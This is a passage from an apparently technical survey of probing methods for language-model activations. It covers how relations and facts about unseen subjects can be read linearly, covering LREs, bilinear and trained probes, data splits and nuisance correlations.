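| Crosses (a bridge and a river) | 89.6% | 15,572 | 1.09 |
| Sport | 76.1% | 2,170 | 1.00 |
| Follows | 69.8% | 1,706,612 | 1.94 |
| Child | 47.6% | 1,216,423 | 2.00 |
| Mother | 46.5% | 371,609 | 2.00 |
| Spouse | 40.7% | 826,642 | 2.03 |
| Part of | 39.8% | 576,931 | 1.66 |

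Popovič and Färber found that precision, the share of a probe's predictions of a relation that are correct, was lower for relations with many distinct objects and for pairs with several links. It was higher when the sentences for a relation used similar words and when the probe relied mostly on a few heads. They suggest possible explanations, such as that several relations between the same two people overlap in the activation. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because there are only 16 relations and the number of objects rises with the number of links.

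The table is also consistent with the concern that the probe partly detects the kind of answer rather than the relation itself. Mother, child and spouse all link one person to another. Voice type also has people as subjects, but its answers are words such as "soprano", and its score is almost twice as high. A probe that detected only that a sentence concerned a family relation would have to guess among the three, and would identify at most 33.3% of these sentences correctly. The probe's actual average over the three relations is 46.2%. The activations therefore contain some information about which family relation is meant, but the probe extracts much less of it than the overall score of 72.1% suggests.

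These sentences are also hard to label from individual words. One example describes a woman as the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger Shroff. The label is "child" because the question is about Jackie and Tiger, but the sentence contains the words "wife" and "mother".

Popovič and Färber tested directly whether their probes relied on such words. Because the probe is linear and each head's vector is a sum over earlier tokens, the evidence for a prediction can be divided among the tokens without any approximation. Let x(j) be the part of the probe's input that comes from token j, and let Δw be the weights of the predicted relation minus a weighted average of the weights of the other relations. Then

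Δw · x = Σⱼ Δw · x(j),

and each term on the right is the score of one token. For a sentence about a bridge over a river, the tokens of "crosses" had high scores, but so did "Bridge", which often goes with the relation without expressing it.

Popovič and Färber compared these scores with a measure of how characteristic each token was of the predicted relation in the training sentences. The average rank correlation was weak, between 0.095 and 0.115. The two measures agreed strongly in only 5.3% to 7.7% of the probes' errors. They counted agreement as strong when the correlation was at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive evidence was on characteristic tokens. They conclude that word cues may contribute to the probes' predictions but do not primarily drive them.

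The support for that conclusion is moderate. Nearly half of the positive evidence, 47.5% to 49.1%, fell on characteristic tokens. The count of suspicious cases includes only errors, so it misses any correct predictions that relied on a word cue. Five sentences per relation are also too few to identify all the words associated with it. If "river" were missing from the training sentences about bridges, the test would not count it as a cue, even though the language model may represent it much like words that did appear in them.

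### Relations that no sentence expresses

Cao and colleagues trained a probe to classify how two nouns are related. They took the nouns from different sentences, such as "gym" from one and "building" from another, so that no phrase like "is a kind of" could reveal the relation. The classes were more general term, more specific term, whole, part, synonym, antonym and unrelated.

An ordinary linear probe is poorly suited to pairs. If its input is the two activations e(w) and e(v) placed end to end, the score of a relation is

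a · e(w) + b · e(v) + c.

The second word then adds the same amount whatever the first word is, so the probe cannot compare the two and is prone to the lexical memorisation that Levy and colleagues described. Cao and colleagues used a bilinear probe instead, in which each relation r has a matrix Wᵣ and the score is

zᵣ = e(w)ᵀ Wᵣ e(v).

For a fixed first word, the score is still a weighted sum of the coordinates of the second word's activation, but the weights now depend on the first word. This makes the probe large. With 4,096 coordinates per activation and seven classes, it has about 117 million weights.

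A probe with so many weights needs a strict split between training and test words. Cao and colleagues divided the dictionary forms of the words into four folds, so that "body" and "bodies" always stayed together, and discarded every pair with one word in the training folds and the other in the test fold. If words were paired at random, this would leave nine sixteenths of the pairs for training and one sixteenth for testing, and discard the other six sixteenths. They repeated the procedure ten times with different divisions.

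Probes can be much less accurate on words that were not in their training data. Cao and colleagues report that Ravichander and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural probe on BERT to decide whether one word is a more general term for another. Its accuracy was above 90% when only the general term was missing from the training data, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were missing.

The new scores were also low. The table gives F1 for the final layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best of the three language models overall. The last column shows this F1 minus the score of the same kind of probe trained on random vectors. That probe could learn only how common each relation is.

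| Relation of the second word to the first | F1 | F1 above the random-vector probe |
|---|---|---|
| More general term | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| More specific term | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Whole | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Part | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The probe is better at recognising that two words are unrelated than at identifying any particular relation. The low scores for antonyms may partly reflect a shortage of data, since there were only 137 pairs of antonymous word senses, compared with more than 3,500 pairs for each of the first two relations. A shortage of data is less likely to explain the low scores for synonyms, because there were 1,637 synonym pairs and the part–whole relations scored higher with about 350 pairs each.

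Cao and colleagues also swapped the two words to check whether the probe predicted the reverse relation. For "more general term", LLaMA's probe was right in both orders for only 25% of the pairs. They then trained probes on direct steps, such as robin to bird, and tested them on longer chains, such as robin to animal. The advantage over random vectors shrank as the chains grew longer, and for LLaMA it disappeared at nine steps. A probe that had learned a general rule for "more general term" should do better on both tests.

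Static word vectors from fastText, which ignore the sentence, beat random vectors by an average of 0.16, compared with 0.24 for LLaMA. Much of what the probe can read about these relations is therefore available from the words alone. Removing word identity from LLaMA's activations lowered the score for "more general term" by an average of 0.17, while removing the correct context lowered it by 0.06. In ModernBERT, which reads the text on both sides of a word, removing the correct context lowered the score more (0.15) than removing word identity did (0.11).

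This result differs greatly from Popovič and Färber's 90%, but the two studies differ in more than whether the text states the relation. Cao and colleagues used more classes, very uneven class sizes, and relations between word meanings instead of facts about people and places. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a probe with high accuracy on sentences that express a relation can also read that relation wherever the two subjects occur.

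### Relations between new names

Inventing the facts is another way to prevent a probe from relying on memorised ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues described small structures to a language model, such as a scene with a ball left of a plane and below a shirt. The structures covered spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps, the order of mathematical variables, and people who follow or help each other. They assigned the names to positions at random, so the model could not have learned the relations in pretraining.

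Their Polar Probe represents a relation between two names by the difference between their activations. A trained matrix B maps this difference to a smaller space, usually with 512 dimensions:

δ(i, j) = B(hᵢ − hⱼ).

The vector δ should be short when the two names are closely connected in the structure, and its direction should indicate the type of relation. For each type r, such as "left of", the probe learns a prototype vector pᵣ, and training rotates δ towards pᵣ for pairs with that relation. The text ends with a list of all the names in a fixed order, and the probe reads them there so that it can't use how close together they occur in the description, where related names tend to be near each other.

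In Llama-3-8B, the probe worked best around layers 12 to 15. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances reached about 0.80 for new structures and was between about 0.50 and 0.70 for relation types, depending on the area. These correlations cannot be compared directly with the accuracies in the other studies.

Diego-Simón and colleagues first tested on structures that used the same 13 names per area as the training data. When they replaced these names with 13 others, the scores fell substantially but stayed well above the random baseline. The difference between two activations contains both the relation and the fixed difference between the names, such as "ball" and "plane". A probe trained on 13 names can learn to cancel the differences among them, but it has not been trained to cancel the differences that new names introduce. This may explain the drop, and training on more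 names would test that.

The abstract also claims that the probes generalise to new relation types. However, the experiment only reworded existing relations, replacing "to the right of" with "rightward of" and "less than" with "fewer than". The scores fell modestly. The probe could not have named a new relation type, because it would have had no prototype for it.

The scores for both distance and type were lower for larger structures with more names, even with new probes trained for each size. For the metro maps and for people who follow or help each other, adding two names more than halved the type score.

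Some structures do not fit the geometry. Suppose the step from a person to their mother is always the vector m, and the step to their father is always f. Then the mother's father (m + f) and the father's mother (f + m) are at the same point, although they are different people. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore expect the code to hold only locally in family trees. They also found that the directions for the five areas had little in common, except that spatial layouts overlapped with the order of variables. So a probe for relations between objects in a scene would be of little use for relations between people.

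Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changed the model's answers. They converted a prototype back into a direction in the model's activation space, v = B⁺pᵣ, where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B, and added a multiple of v to the activation of the name that was the correct answer. In the middle layers, adding the vector made the correct answer more likely, and subtracting the vector made that answer less likely. Merely damaging the activation would probably have lowered the probability in both cases. But they did not test random vectors of the same length, so the experiment does not show how much the effect depends on using the probe's directions.

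Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, studied an even simpler case in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. A typical text states that Lina is red and Niko is blue, and then asks about one of them. The relation of interest is whether the two colours match. Let a be +1 or −1 for Lina's colour, b for Niko's colour, and r for the person in the question. Shu divides the activation into

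h = μ + aA + bB + rR + abI₁ + arI₂ + brI₃ + abrI₄.

The product ab is +1 when the colours match and −1 when they differ. The vector I₁ therefore contains the activation's information about whether the colours match, regardless of which person the question concerns. Each group of names has its own I₁, and a probe can work for new names only if these vectors point in similar directions.

An axis fitted to one set of names largely carries over to new names. Shu fitted a single axis to 128 groups of names and measured how much of the squared length of I₁ it covered for 64 groups with other names. In the middle layers, it covered 84.9% for GPT-2, 79.9% for Qwen and 89.0% for Llama. A random direction in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space would cover 0.13% on average. Both sets used the same colours and sentence template, so the result applies only to new names.

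Coverage uses squared lengths, so a vector that points exactly the wrong way counts as fully covered, even though a probe would misclassify its cases. Another of Shu's experiments suggests that the sign usually carries over to new names. Shu removed the match component from activations for new names, then inserted a direction estimated from the training names. In all three models, this brought the model's preference between the possible answers closer to its original value than inserting the reversed direction did.

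Transfer to new words was much weaker. When different words stood for the same category, the original axis distinguished matching from non-matching pairs with 50.2% accuracy in GPT-2, 57.8% in Qwen and 64.1% in Llama, where chance is 50%. When a third value was added but identical values still had identical words, accuracy was 66.9%, 99.8% and 99.9%, respectively. Much of what transfers to new names in the two larger models may therefore be a signal that the same word occurs twice, rather than a general representation of two subjects sharing a property.

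## Can a fact about an unseen subject be read from its representation?

A relation probe identifies which relation a prompt is about, such as "capital of". A probe for the fact itself must get from the activation for "France" to the answer "Paris". That activation need not contain the relation, because the researcher fits a separate probe for each relation. Even when "France" comes before the relation in the prompt, its activation may contain the capital, currency and continent, and a different probe could read each one.

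An ordinary classifier cannot read every relation from an unseen subject's representation, because it can predict only answers that occur in its training data. If Peru is held out, no training country has Lima as its capital, so the probe cannot predict Lima. On the invented data set it would score 0% on the capitals of held-out countries, even if the activations clearly encoded them. This problem does not arise for continents, which many countries share. One solution is to predict a vector instead of a class. The language model's output matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the vector into a word.

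### Deriving a linear map from the model

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) derived a map of this kind from the model's own computation. They called it a linear relational embedding (LRE), after a method by Paccanaro and Hinton that represented relations as matrices.

Let s be the activation at the last subject token after a middle layer. Let o be the final-layer activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes the next token. If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the layers in between act as a function, o = F(s). This function is not linear, but near the activation sᵢ of a reference subject such as Italy it is approximately

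F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. Jᵢ is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the rate at which each coordinate of the output changes with each coordinate of the input. Averaging over several reference subjects gives F(s) ≈ Ws + b, with

W = mean(Jᵢ) and b = mean(F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ).

In practice, this map is too flat. Hernandez and colleagues compared pairs of subjects in four relations and found that the model's output changed, on average, 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. They therefore multiply W by a constant β, usually greater than 1:

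o ≈ βWs + b.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, also put β into the constant b, which turns the approximation into

o ≈ mean(F(sᵢ)) + β · mean(Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)).

The first term is the same for every subject, so only the second can distinguish France from Peru. If β is too small, the first term dominates and the map gives nearly the same answer for every country.

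The usual score for an LRE is its faithfulness, the proportion of subjects for which its top token matches the model's. If the model wrongly gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, a faithful LRE would also produce "Sydney". Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J and kept only facts that the model answered correctly. Mean faithfulness was 0.43 with β at 1 and 0.59 with β at 2.25. With β at 0, the LRE gives the same answer for every subject in a relation, and it still scored 0.17.

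Eight examples were enough to estimate each LRE. A linear regression from s to o with the same eight examples did worse, which is unsurprising because each example gives the regression only one pair of vectors, while a Jacobian describes how the output responds to a change in any direction.

### How often LREs agree with the model

The LRE's faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations in GPT-J. For a company's chief executive, however, the LRE and the four other linear methods all scored 6% or less, although GPT-J produced the correct name for dozens of companies. Faithfulness varied little with the wording of the prompt. It ranged from 84% to 87% across four wordings of the capital question, and from 41% to 46% across three wordings about a person's occupation.

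In a prompt such as "The capital of France is", the relation precedes the subject, so the model could already have begun to retrieve the capital at "France". Hernandez and colleagues checked for this by applying the same LREs to activations from prompts that contained only the subject's name. The results were similar, so for many relations the activation contains the answer even when the prompt doesn't state the relation.

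The activation can contain an answer that the model does not give. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and had it complete the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was true only 2% of the time. A linear relational embedding (LRE) applied to the activation at the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time.

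An LRE can also run backwards. If the model gives the output o for Miles Davis (trumpet) and o′ for Cat Stevens (guitar), the change to the subject's activation that should turn one answer into the other is

Δs = W⁺(o′ − o),

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. Hernandez and colleagues call the success rate of such edits causality. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, describe a related method by Chanin and colleagues (2024), who inverted LREs to obtain directions for individual concepts. A direction for "plays the guitar" would allow a researcher to score any musician's activation with a single weighted sum.

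Rohweder and colleagues found a similarly wide spread in OLMo-3-7B, a newer model. The LRE for a country's capital agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and the LRE for a person's father 7.5%. Neither score was measured on held-out subjects. For each relation, they tried 36 combinations of layer and β and kept the one that did best on the subjects they scored. Those subjects included eight that appeared as examples in the prompt and the eight reference subjects used to estimate W and b, which together make up 16 of the 24 countries in the capital relation. The LRE agreed with the model on 21 countries, so its agreement on the other eight could be anywhere from 63% to 100%. The low figure for fathers is more secure, because 16 subjects hardly matter among more than 900 and choosing the best setting could only have raised the score.

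Another of their experiments is a better test of new countries. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B names both cities correctly. For each country, they computed an LRE from the other 21 and used it to predict the capital. The prediction was right for 12 of the 22 (55%), including seven of the nine countries from the original data set but only five of the 13 added ones, which are rarer in text. Typical errors were "Paris" for Ivory Coast and Morocco, or the country's own name. Even this test was not fully independent, because Rohweder and colleagues had chosen β partly by looking at seven of these countries.

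In the same experiment, Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant b from the capital LRE with the subject term βWs from the largest-city LRE. This combination still produced 12 correct capitals, while the constant alone produced none. The subject term therefore seems to supply information about the country, while the constant largely determines which fact about it is produced.

### Training a map to the answer's output vector

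An LRE approximates what the model does, so it may miss a fact that is linearly present but retrieved by the model another way. With enough examples, a researcher can train a map directly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, did this for 42 relations about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. They asked the language model Claude to compile the facts and to skip any subject it was unsure of.

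For each relation, the probe computes a vector from the subject's activation,

v = A(Bs) + c,

where A and B are trained matrices and c is a constant. The target is D(t), the row of the model's output matrix for the first token t of the correct answer. Training minimises 1 − cos(v, D(t)), which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. At test time, the probe ranks every token in the vocabulary by how closely its row matches v. Unlike a classifier, it can therefore produce an answer that was not in its training data.

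The training and test sets shared no subjects, with 80% of each relation's subjects used for training and 20% for testing. This separation was essential because, for Llama-3.1-8B, A and B contain about 4.2 million weights, and there were fewer than 700 people to train on.

The table gives the range across five language models at the best layer. Hits@1 is the proportion of test facts for which the correct token ranked first.

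| Subjects | Hits@1 |
|---|---|
| People | 0.58–0.66 |
| Companies | 0.47–0.59 |
| Programming languages | 0.45–0.55 |
| Buildings | 0.37–0.59 |
| Films | 0.33–0.46 |

These scores are high for a choice among the whole vocabulary, but in practice the choice is narrower. A probe for a person's gender, for example, soon learns that only a few tokens are ever correct. The names themselves also contain a good deal of information about the attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the correct token's rank, which is 1 if the correct token always comes first. For people, it averaged 0.69 at the best layer and was already 0.44 for the input embeddings.

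Some prompts put the relation before the subject, as in "The century in which Marie Curie was born", so not all of the high scores show what the model represents about a subject before it processes the relation. Ravfogel and colleagues do not report a name-only check like the one for LREs.

They repeated the experiment with three of the models on T-REx, a data set that links Wikipedia text to facts in Wikidata. They averaged the activations over the subject's tokens and kept only facts for which the correct token was among the model's top three predictions. Hits@1 was between 0.53 and 0.55, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for always giving the most common answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, Hits@1 ranged from 0.30 for place of birth to 0.85 for the languages a person speaks.

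Performance on T-REx peaked at about 75% depth in all three models. In the first experiment, the best layer varied more, from a quarter of the way through the network to the final layer. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the final layer was best for all five kinds of subject.

### A small model whose embeddings contain the facts

Ravfogel and colleagues also offer a theory of why a linear map might work. Suppose every answer has its own code of +1s and −1s, and a subject's embedding consists of the codes of its answers, one for each relation, placed end to end. For France, the first block would be the code for Paris, the second the code for the euro, and so on. A linear map could then read the capital by copying the first block.

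The model must then select one block when a prompt asks about relation j. In the construction, attention combines the subject's embedding with the number j, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) computes, for each coordinate x of each block k,

ReLU(x − 2|k − j|) − ReLU(−x − 2|k − j|).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the requested block, k equals j, so the expression becomes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is x. In every other block, |k − j| is at least 1. Since x is +1 or −1, neither x − 2|k − j| nor −x − 2|k − j| can be positive, so the result is zero and only the requested answer remains. The network stores no facts, because they are all in the embeddings.

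Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a code of 6 log₂ N coordinates per answer is enough for N subjects, so an embedding that covers R relations needs at most 6R log₂ N + 1 coordinates. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 1,153 coordinates.

They then trained one-layer transformers on random facts to see whether training produces a similar solution. With 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, 128 coordinates, far fewer than in the proof, were enough to memorise every fact. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from subjects' embeddings to the vectors of their answers and tested it on subjects not used in the fit. Accuracy was close to perfect whenever the model was large enough to learn the facts. When they fixed the subject embeddings at random values during training, the model could still memorise the facts with enough coordinates, but the linear map performed at chance.

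This is unusually clean evidence about unseen subjects. The facts were random, so a subject's identity did not help predict the answer. Within each relation, every subject had a different answer, so the map could not succeed by repeating answers from its training data.

A further experiment supports the idea that the MLP only selects. Ravfogel and colleagues invented random facts, used the linear maps to calculate embeddings that should encode them, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model answered many questions about these facts correctly. The errors of models that were too small also fit the theory. With 48 coordinates and 16 relations, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were the same subject's answer to a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected if errors were random.

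None of this shows that a pretrained language model works the same way. The small models had one layer, one token per subject and nothing to learn except the facts. In pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues established only that answers are linearly readable, not that the facts sit in the embeddings or that an MLP selects among them. Answers would also be linearly readable if feed-forward layers looked up facts about France and wrote them into France's activation.

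Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on ordinary sentences about their 42 relations, and its facts were easier to read before the layer (Hits@1 of 0.71) than after it (0.52). In the pretrained models, by contrast, facts became easier to read as the layers processed the name. That makes sense if a model must combine several tokens to identify the subject, but it means the small model is at best a guide to what the later layers do.

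### Matching the model's probabilities

Faithfulness compares only the top answers. If the model gives "past" a probability of 51% and the probe gives it 99%, they still agree. Valer and colleagues trained a probe to match the probabilities themselves. They choose a small set of possible answers, such as "past", "present" and "future", and fit a multinomial probe that gives each answer y a probability q(y). Its targets are the probabilities p(y) that the language model assigns when it answers a question about the text. Training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

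Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y)),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

For the tense of a sentence, the divergence on test data was about 0.02 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B. Suppose the model's probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%. A probe that gave 83%, 8.5% and 8.5% would have a divergence of 0.02, and one that gave 60%, 20% and 20% would have 0.23, though both would have the right top answer.

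Probes that predict a model's most likely answer about equally well can still differ in divergence. Valer and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, another linear classifier, to predict Llama's most likely answer about tense. Its F1 was 0.94, compared with 0.95 for the KL probe, but its divergence was 0.76.

The KL probe learns to predict the model's answers, whether or not they are correct. When the question was whether a sentence expresses an opinion, the probe's F1 was 0.88 against Llama's answers but 0.63 against the true labels, because Llama often answered wrongly. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their probes to predict the correct answer, so a low score can mean that the model has not learned the fact.

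Rewording the question changed the results in some cases. For identifying the language of a sentence, the probe's F1 against Llama's answers was 0.98 when the question was in English and 0.90 when it was in Italian. For whether a statement is true, the divergence in Gemma was 0.42 when the permitted answers were "True" and "False" and 0.27 when they were "Yes" and "No", while in Llama it was 0.04 for both. The probe's input contains only the sentence, so the activation is the same for every wording, and only the answers the probe has to match change.

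The evidence about unseen subjects is limited. Valer and colleagues split the data by sentence rather than by subject, so statements about the same city could appear in both the training and test sets.

### Why some relations are easier to read than others

Rohweder and colleagues suggest that an LRE works well when the answer is something the subject already brings to mind, such as Paris for France. They tested this with what they call an entity lens. It uses the same kind of averaged Jacobian as an LRE, but with the neutral prompt "France is known for" instead of a question about capitals. One version multiplies the Jacobians by the subject's activation,

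mean(Jᵢs),

and another subtracts the activation of each reference subject first,

mean(Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)).

The model's output matrix turns the result into a ranking of all tokens. Rohweder and colleagues then looked up the rank of the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. The lens itself receives no information about the relation.

Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the rank correlation between the lens score and LRE faithfulness was 0.74. The table shows eight of these relations. Its last column converts the published lens scores back into approximate ranks, where a lower number means the answer was more prominent.

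| Relation | LRE faithfulness | Subjects per answer | Median rank of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport a person plays | 95% | 63.6 | 17 |
| Continent of a landmark | 92% | 189.4 | 270 |
| Largest city of a country | 92% | 1.0 | 6 |
| Capital of a country | 87.5% | 1.0 | 7 |
| University a person attended | 59% | 1.3 | 24,000 |
| Currency of a country | 40% | 1.3 | 31,000 |
| Father of a person | 7.5% | 1.0 | 5,100 |
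| Chief executive of a company | 5% | 1.0 | 32,000 |

Capitals and fathers both have about one subject per answer, but their median ranks with the lens are 7 and 5,100, so the number of possible answers cannot explain the whole difference between them. The correlation was about as strong (0.76) after Rohweder and colleagues adjusted for the number of subjects per answer, and it stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out each domain in turn.

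There are reasons to be cautious about the explanation. Some correlation is to be expected because the lens and the LRE are similar calculations on the same activations. The correlation was weaker in the six other models, from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma-2-9B, and it depended on the neutral prompt. In Qwen3-8B it was 0.34 with the original prompt and 0.66 after Rohweder and colleagues added a line break at the start because of unusually large activations at the first position. The lens was also much worse at predicting which individual facts an LRE would get right. Within a relation, the median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.24.

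Rohweder and colleagues attribute the weak results for individual facts partly to the data. The model retrieves facts about the wrong person for some names. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" among its top five tokens, which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel better. Another problem is that the methods compare only the first token of an answer. The relations for presidents' birth and election years originally had a faithfulness of 100% because the first token of every answer was a space. After the researchers corrected this, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. With the uncorrected scores, the main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

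The frequency of facts in the training text is another possible explanation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subject and object of a fact appeared together in the pretraining data, for 25 factual relations. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.82 with causality, the success rate of edits made with an inverted LRE. In OLMo-7B and GPT-J, average causality exceeded 0.9 once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 to 2,000 times, compared with about 4,400 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. The relationship also held early in training, so the finished model's capability does not fully explain it.

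Rohweder and colleagues found weaker correlations between frequency and faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B: 0.46 for documents that mention both subject and object, 0.57 for those that mention the object and 0.14 for those that mention the subject. These figures are not directly comparable with Merullo and colleagues' 0.82, because the models, the measures of success and the types of correlation differ. Frequency and prominence are also compatible explanations. If France and Paris often appear together in a model's training data, the model is likely to produce "Paris" when a prompt mentions France.

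### When subjects share an answer

A subject-disjoint split keeps France out of the training set, but it does not keep out the answers to questions about France. Germany has the same currency and continent. Suppose that m subjects share an answer and that each has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The chance that a held-out subject's answer also occurs in training is

1 − 0.2^(m−1).

The chance that a test subject's answer also appears in the training data is 0 if the answer belongs to only one subject, 80% if two subjects share it and 96% if three do. When a relation has few distinct answers, nearly every test answer appears in the training data, and a classifier can score well by predicting the common ones more often.

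The relation between landmarks and continents is an extreme case. Merullo and colleagues left it out because the answer is Antarctica for 74% of the landmarks in the data. Its faithfulness in the table above is 92%. If the model also answers "Antarctica" 74% of the time, an LRE could reach 92% by matching the model on all of those landmarks and on only 69% of the others (18 of every 26).

The result for universities is worse. OLMo-3-7B's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people (59%). The LRE's faithfulness was also 59%, so a map that produced "University" for every person would have done equally well.

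Comparing a probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer catches both problems, and the T-REx probes clearly passed that test. But a probe could also pass by choosing well among a handful of common answers and failing on the rest. To detect this, a researcher can average accuracy over answers instead of subjects, so that Antarctica counts no more than Europe. A stricter test holds out answers as well as subjects, for example by putting every French speaker in the test set. A classifier would then score zero on French speakers, but an LRE or a trained map to output vectors could still succeed.

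## Does the probe read the attribute itself or something that goes with it?

Splitting by subject does not remove correlations that hold across the whole population. Suppose that in the invented data set, 45 of the 50 people have names of two or more words and 45 of the 50 countries have one-word names. A probe that could read only the number of words would distinguish people from countries with about 90% accuracy, even on held-out subjects.

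A probe may be able to read name length for held-out subjects, but this does not show that a domain probe depends on name length. Even if name length is perfectly decodable, it has no effect on a domain probe that gives no weight to the directions containing it.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found a case in which such correlations probably raised the scores on new items. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on seven text-embedding models to predict language learners' proficiency level from their essays. The essays came from nine collections that differed in language, topic and mix of levels. In one English collection, 373 of 488 essays were at level B2 or above, compared with 2 of 806 in the Italian one. A probe that detected only whether an essay was in Italian could therefore correctly place almost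 all the Italian essays below B2.

The probes' average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.587 on new essays from the same collections and 0.379 on collections absent from training. This kappa measures agreement with the assigned levels, is 0 at chance and counts large errors more heavily. A baseline that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words also fell, from about 0.45 to 0.34, so the activations do not account for all of the drop. But the probes' advantage over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what the activations added did not carry over to a new collection.

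### Nuisance attributes in the activations

Wording should be easy to read in the invented data set. The text before the name is different in each of the five wordings ("France's capital is" has none), so a wording probe could in principle score 100% even at the last subject token.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep information they are not asked about. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked, for example, whether there was a blue sphere. At the best layer, linear probes could predict the sphere's size and material almost perfectly, although neither was in the question. The probes could also predict the colours and shapes of the other objects. Only the sphere's position was noticeably harder to predict.

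Fedzechkina and colleagues kept all questions about a picture on the same side of the split, so the probes could not succeed by recognising pictures from training. However, the new pictures contained the same few kinds of object. The experiment also provides little evidence about how well a text model represents the length of a name or the gender of an unfamiliar person. It does show that a model can retain a lot of information that its current task does not require, so a nuisance attribute may well be available to a probe.

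### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) gives a short proof that a probe can get a perfect score and still depend on a nuisance attribute. Klein compares a probe whose score is T with one whose score is T + 0.5N, where T is 1 for a person and 0 for a country, and N is 1 for a name of two or more words and 0 for a one-word name.

| Subject | T | N | T + 0.5N |
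|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Plato | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New Zealand | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either score, a threshold of 0.75 puts every person on one side and every country on the other, so both probes have an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1. The same is true for any weight on N between 0 and 1. At a weight of 1, Plato and New Zealand would tie.

The difference appears only when N changes and T does not. If a researcher shortens "Marie Curie" to "Curie", the first score stays at 1 and the second drops from 1.5 to 1. Testing on more subjects would not reveal the difference, because the two probes classify every possible subject the same way.

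One might expect training to give N no weight when T alone is enough. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this is not so. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, one for domain and one for name length, with these values:

- long-named person: (1, 1)
- short-named country: (−1, −1)
- short-named person: (3, −1)
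- long-named country: (−3, 1)

The first coordinate alone classifies all four subjects correctly. With weights (1, 0), the subjects nearest the boundary are 1 away from it. With equal weights, all four are √2, or about 1.41, away. A training method that maximises the smallest distance, called the margin, therefore gives name length as much weight as domain, even though name length alone would misclassify two of the four subjects.

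Kumar and colleagues' proof requires the nuisance to agree with the label only for the examples nearest the boundary. The result also applies to logistic regression without a penalty, which approaches the maximum-margin solution if training on separable data continues long enough. An L2 penalty can have a similar effect. If two features always agree, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same scores as weights of 1 and 0, but the sum of their squares is half as large.

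### Measuring dependence on a nuisance

Klein measured how large the problem is in four settings, each with a target and a nuisance.

| Setting | Target | Nuisance | Edits meant to change only the nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | People rewrote the comments on food |
| BiasBios (biographies) | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | A language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names |
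| Amazon-Neg (product reviews) | Negative opinion | Words such as "not" and "never" | A language model replaced phrases |
| Amazon-1P (product reviews) | Negative opinion | Words such as "I" and "my" | A language model replaced phrases |

The activations came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, at seven depths, averaged over the tokens of each text. For each setting and model, Klein compared 70 standard linear probes, including logistic regressions with different penalties and simple differences between class means. The training samples had one of three levels of correlation,

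ρ = P(N = 1 | T = 1) = P(N = 0 | T = 0).

At ρ = 0.5, the target and nuisance are unrelated. At ρ = 0.9, they agree in nine texts out of ten. Besides ordinary AUROC, Klein used three measures:

- **Leakage** is how well the score s predicts the nuisance when the target is fixed, ½ Σₜ |AUROC(s → N | T = t) − 0.5|. It ranges from 0 to 0.5.
- **Conflict** is the AUROC for the target on only those texts where target and nuisance disagree.
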